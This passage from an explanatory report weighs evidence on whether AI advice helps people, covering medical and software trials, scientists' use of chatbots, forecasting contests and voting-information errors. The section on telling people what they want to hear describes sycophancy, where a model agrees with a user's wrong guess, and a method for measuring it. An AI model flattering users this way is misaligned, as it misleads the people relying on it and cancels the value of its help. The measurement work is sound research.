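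People with some medical training may gain more from a model's help. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 students, in which those with a language model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. For one case, a rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and 0%. The students probably knew which facts to give the model and which of its suggestions made sense, whereas many of Bean and colleagues' participants did not. The trial was small, and it measured only how well students did while using the model. Finding out whether they learned anything would require testing them again without it.

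The hardest test is whether patients get better. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 trial with 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to use the clinics' record system with or without an AI that checked and commented on their notes. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and do much of the work that doctors do elsewhere.

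Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the AI prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients, but the plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures to one more. Any effect on patients' health was too small for the trial to detect, partly because most patients recover with or without the AI. The AI did clearly improve the officers' written diagnoses and treatment plans, at a cost of four cents per patient.

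The officers often didn't fully follow the AI's advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its most serious alerts and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed 19.5% of the alerts fully and 57.3% partly, and ignored the rest. The experts thought the officer's decision was justified in only 28.4% of cases. A better model would not have helped much with the alerts the officers ignored. Similarly, David Reich, the chief clinical officer of a New York hospital group, told TechSpot that an OpenAI model that had done well on emergency diagnoses might be accurate enough to use, but that he did not know how to introduce it in a way that would improve care.

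A study can compare different versions of an AI system's advice. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), patients used an assistant in Google's health app to prepare for an appointment. The three groups had the same screens and the same choice of goals, and only the assistant's hidden instructions differed. This design can show which style of conversation helps people most, but not whether any style helps more than preparing with pen and paper, because every group used AI.

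### Software

METR ran the best-known trial of AI in software development between February and June 2025. Experienced programmers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer when programmers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer, but the programmers thought AI was speeding them up (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*).

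That result is also out of date, and METR had trouble updating it. The second trial, which began in August 2025, had 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the ten who had taken part before spent 18% less time on a task, and the 47 new ones spent 4% less. Neither figure is statistically significant, since both confidence intervals extend to 9% more time. Bowley objects to posts that treat the 18% as a proven gain, because METR considers the data unreliable.

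Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, which was a problem for the study. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take four hours by hand, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others. AI would save her 10 of the 40 hours. If she submits only the five tasks where it makes no difference, the trial will show no benefit.

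METR therefore thinks the true gain was probably larger than it measured and that programmers were faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it can't say by how much. Some programmers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long any one task took. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or giving everyone the same tasks. It could also assign each programmer to use AI for everything or nothing, but then even fewer enthusiasts would join.

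No comparable figure exists for the systems of late 2026. Their much longer time horizons suggest a larger benefit, but the 2025 trial is a reason not to assume one.

### Science

Evidence from science is weaker because it comes mostly from surveys and usage records. Scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues reported saving nearly seven hours a week and spending most of that time on more research. But nobody timed them, and the survey had no comparison group. The programmers METR studied in 2025 also believed they were saving time when they were losing it.

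Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) reports that scientists spend some of the time AI saves them checking its output. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, examined more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists. On average, the scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its work after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed more expertise.

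In the same study, 98% of the scientists who answered a survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. They had all signed up for a ChatGPT plan, so they were likely to be optimistic. A better test would give some laboratories an AI system a year before others and count the findings that later held up.

### Telling people what they want to hear

Sycophancy is a system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It can cancel the benefit of the system's help without affecting its benchmark score, because exam questions seldom mention what the person asking already believes.

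Return to the beginner who is right 60% of the time and has an adviser that is right 85% of the time. Suppose the beginner always states her own guess first, and on a random 40% of questions the adviser simply agrees with it. If she then follows the adviser, her accuracy is:

0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.75

Her uplift has fallen from 25 points to 15. She may also have become more confident in the wrong guesses that the adviser endorsed.

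A tester can measure how often a user's wrong opinion misleads the system by asking every question twice, once neutrally and once with a wrong opinion added, such as "I'm fairly sure it's just stress". The score is the share of correct answers that become wrong when the opinion is added. The added text must contain no new facts, because the system should change its answer when it learns something relevant.

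*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) has a related finding in its title. The scientists judged whether hypotheses connected with their own papers were new, testable and likely to be true. Some of the hypotheses came from the papers and others from AI. A system that rarely says no might favour positive ideas whoever is asking, so this tendency is not quite the same as sycophancy.

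### Calibration and forecasting

An adviser is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true. The expert in the earlier example gained four points only because she could rely on the adviser's signal that it was unsure.

A high score for final answers doesn't guarantee that people will do better with the system's help. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes an April 2026 paper that tested 21 models on 29 medical cases, revealing each case in stages. Every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time, but the models did poorly at listing the possible diagnoses. A doctor needs that list early, when a dangerous condition may be unlikely but still worth testing for.

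Forecasting contests test calibration more directly. Forecasters give probabilities for events in many fields, such as elections, prices and scientific results, and wait to see what happens. Contamination is hardly a problem, because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are made.

Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. These are the average scores for three possible forecasts, where a score closer to zero is better:

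- for a forecast of 70%: 0.7 × ln 0.70 + 0.3 × ln 0.30 ≈ −0.61
- for a forecast of 50%: ln 0.50 ≈ −0.69
- for a forecast of 95%: 0.7 × ln 0.95 + 0.3 × ln 0.05 ≈ −0.93

The honest forecast scores best. The overconfident one does worse than a shrug, even though it is on the right side of 50%.

AI systems now do very well by this standard. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in September's Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) compares teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points.

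This is some of the best evidence that AI has good judgement across fields, since the questions are varied and a bot can't win by sounding confident. It has limits as evidence about advice. Every question has a definite answer by a set date, while someone deciding whether to change career may never learn what would have happened otherwise. The bots were also built for forecasting, so an ordinary chatbot may do worse. Like Microsoft's study, the contests compare people with AI instead of measuring how much AI helps them. To measure that, the contests could add a third team of professionals who can see the bots' forecasts.

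### Invented facts and voting information

Language models sometimes make false statements, and how often they do so depends a good deal on whether they have a reliable text to work from. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, the scientists also checked short descriptions extracted from their own papers. Only 0.3% called the description of their research question a hallucination, and 1.4% said the same about the description of their hypotheses. The scientists were among the people best placed to spot such errors, although one who noticed a small error could have chosen a milder answer.

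Chatbots did much worse on questions about how to vote. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) describes a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, just before the American midterm elections, 14% of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If all seven answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%.

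Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit says it got comparable results on the ordinary website. Microsoft says it has since improved Copilot's answers.

Answering these questions doesn't require expertise, since election offices publish the rules. But the rules differ between states and change between elections, so a model that relies on old text will get some of them wrong. Anthropic's models were helping to prove famous theorems in the same autumn, so their abilities were very uneven.

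A voter who asks for a deadline doesn't know it, so she is unlikely to notice a wrong answer and may lose her vote. According to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 21% of American adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. Many of them would have been in the position of the expert who is right 90% of the time if they had asked for an election date, because they could easily have found it on the official website.
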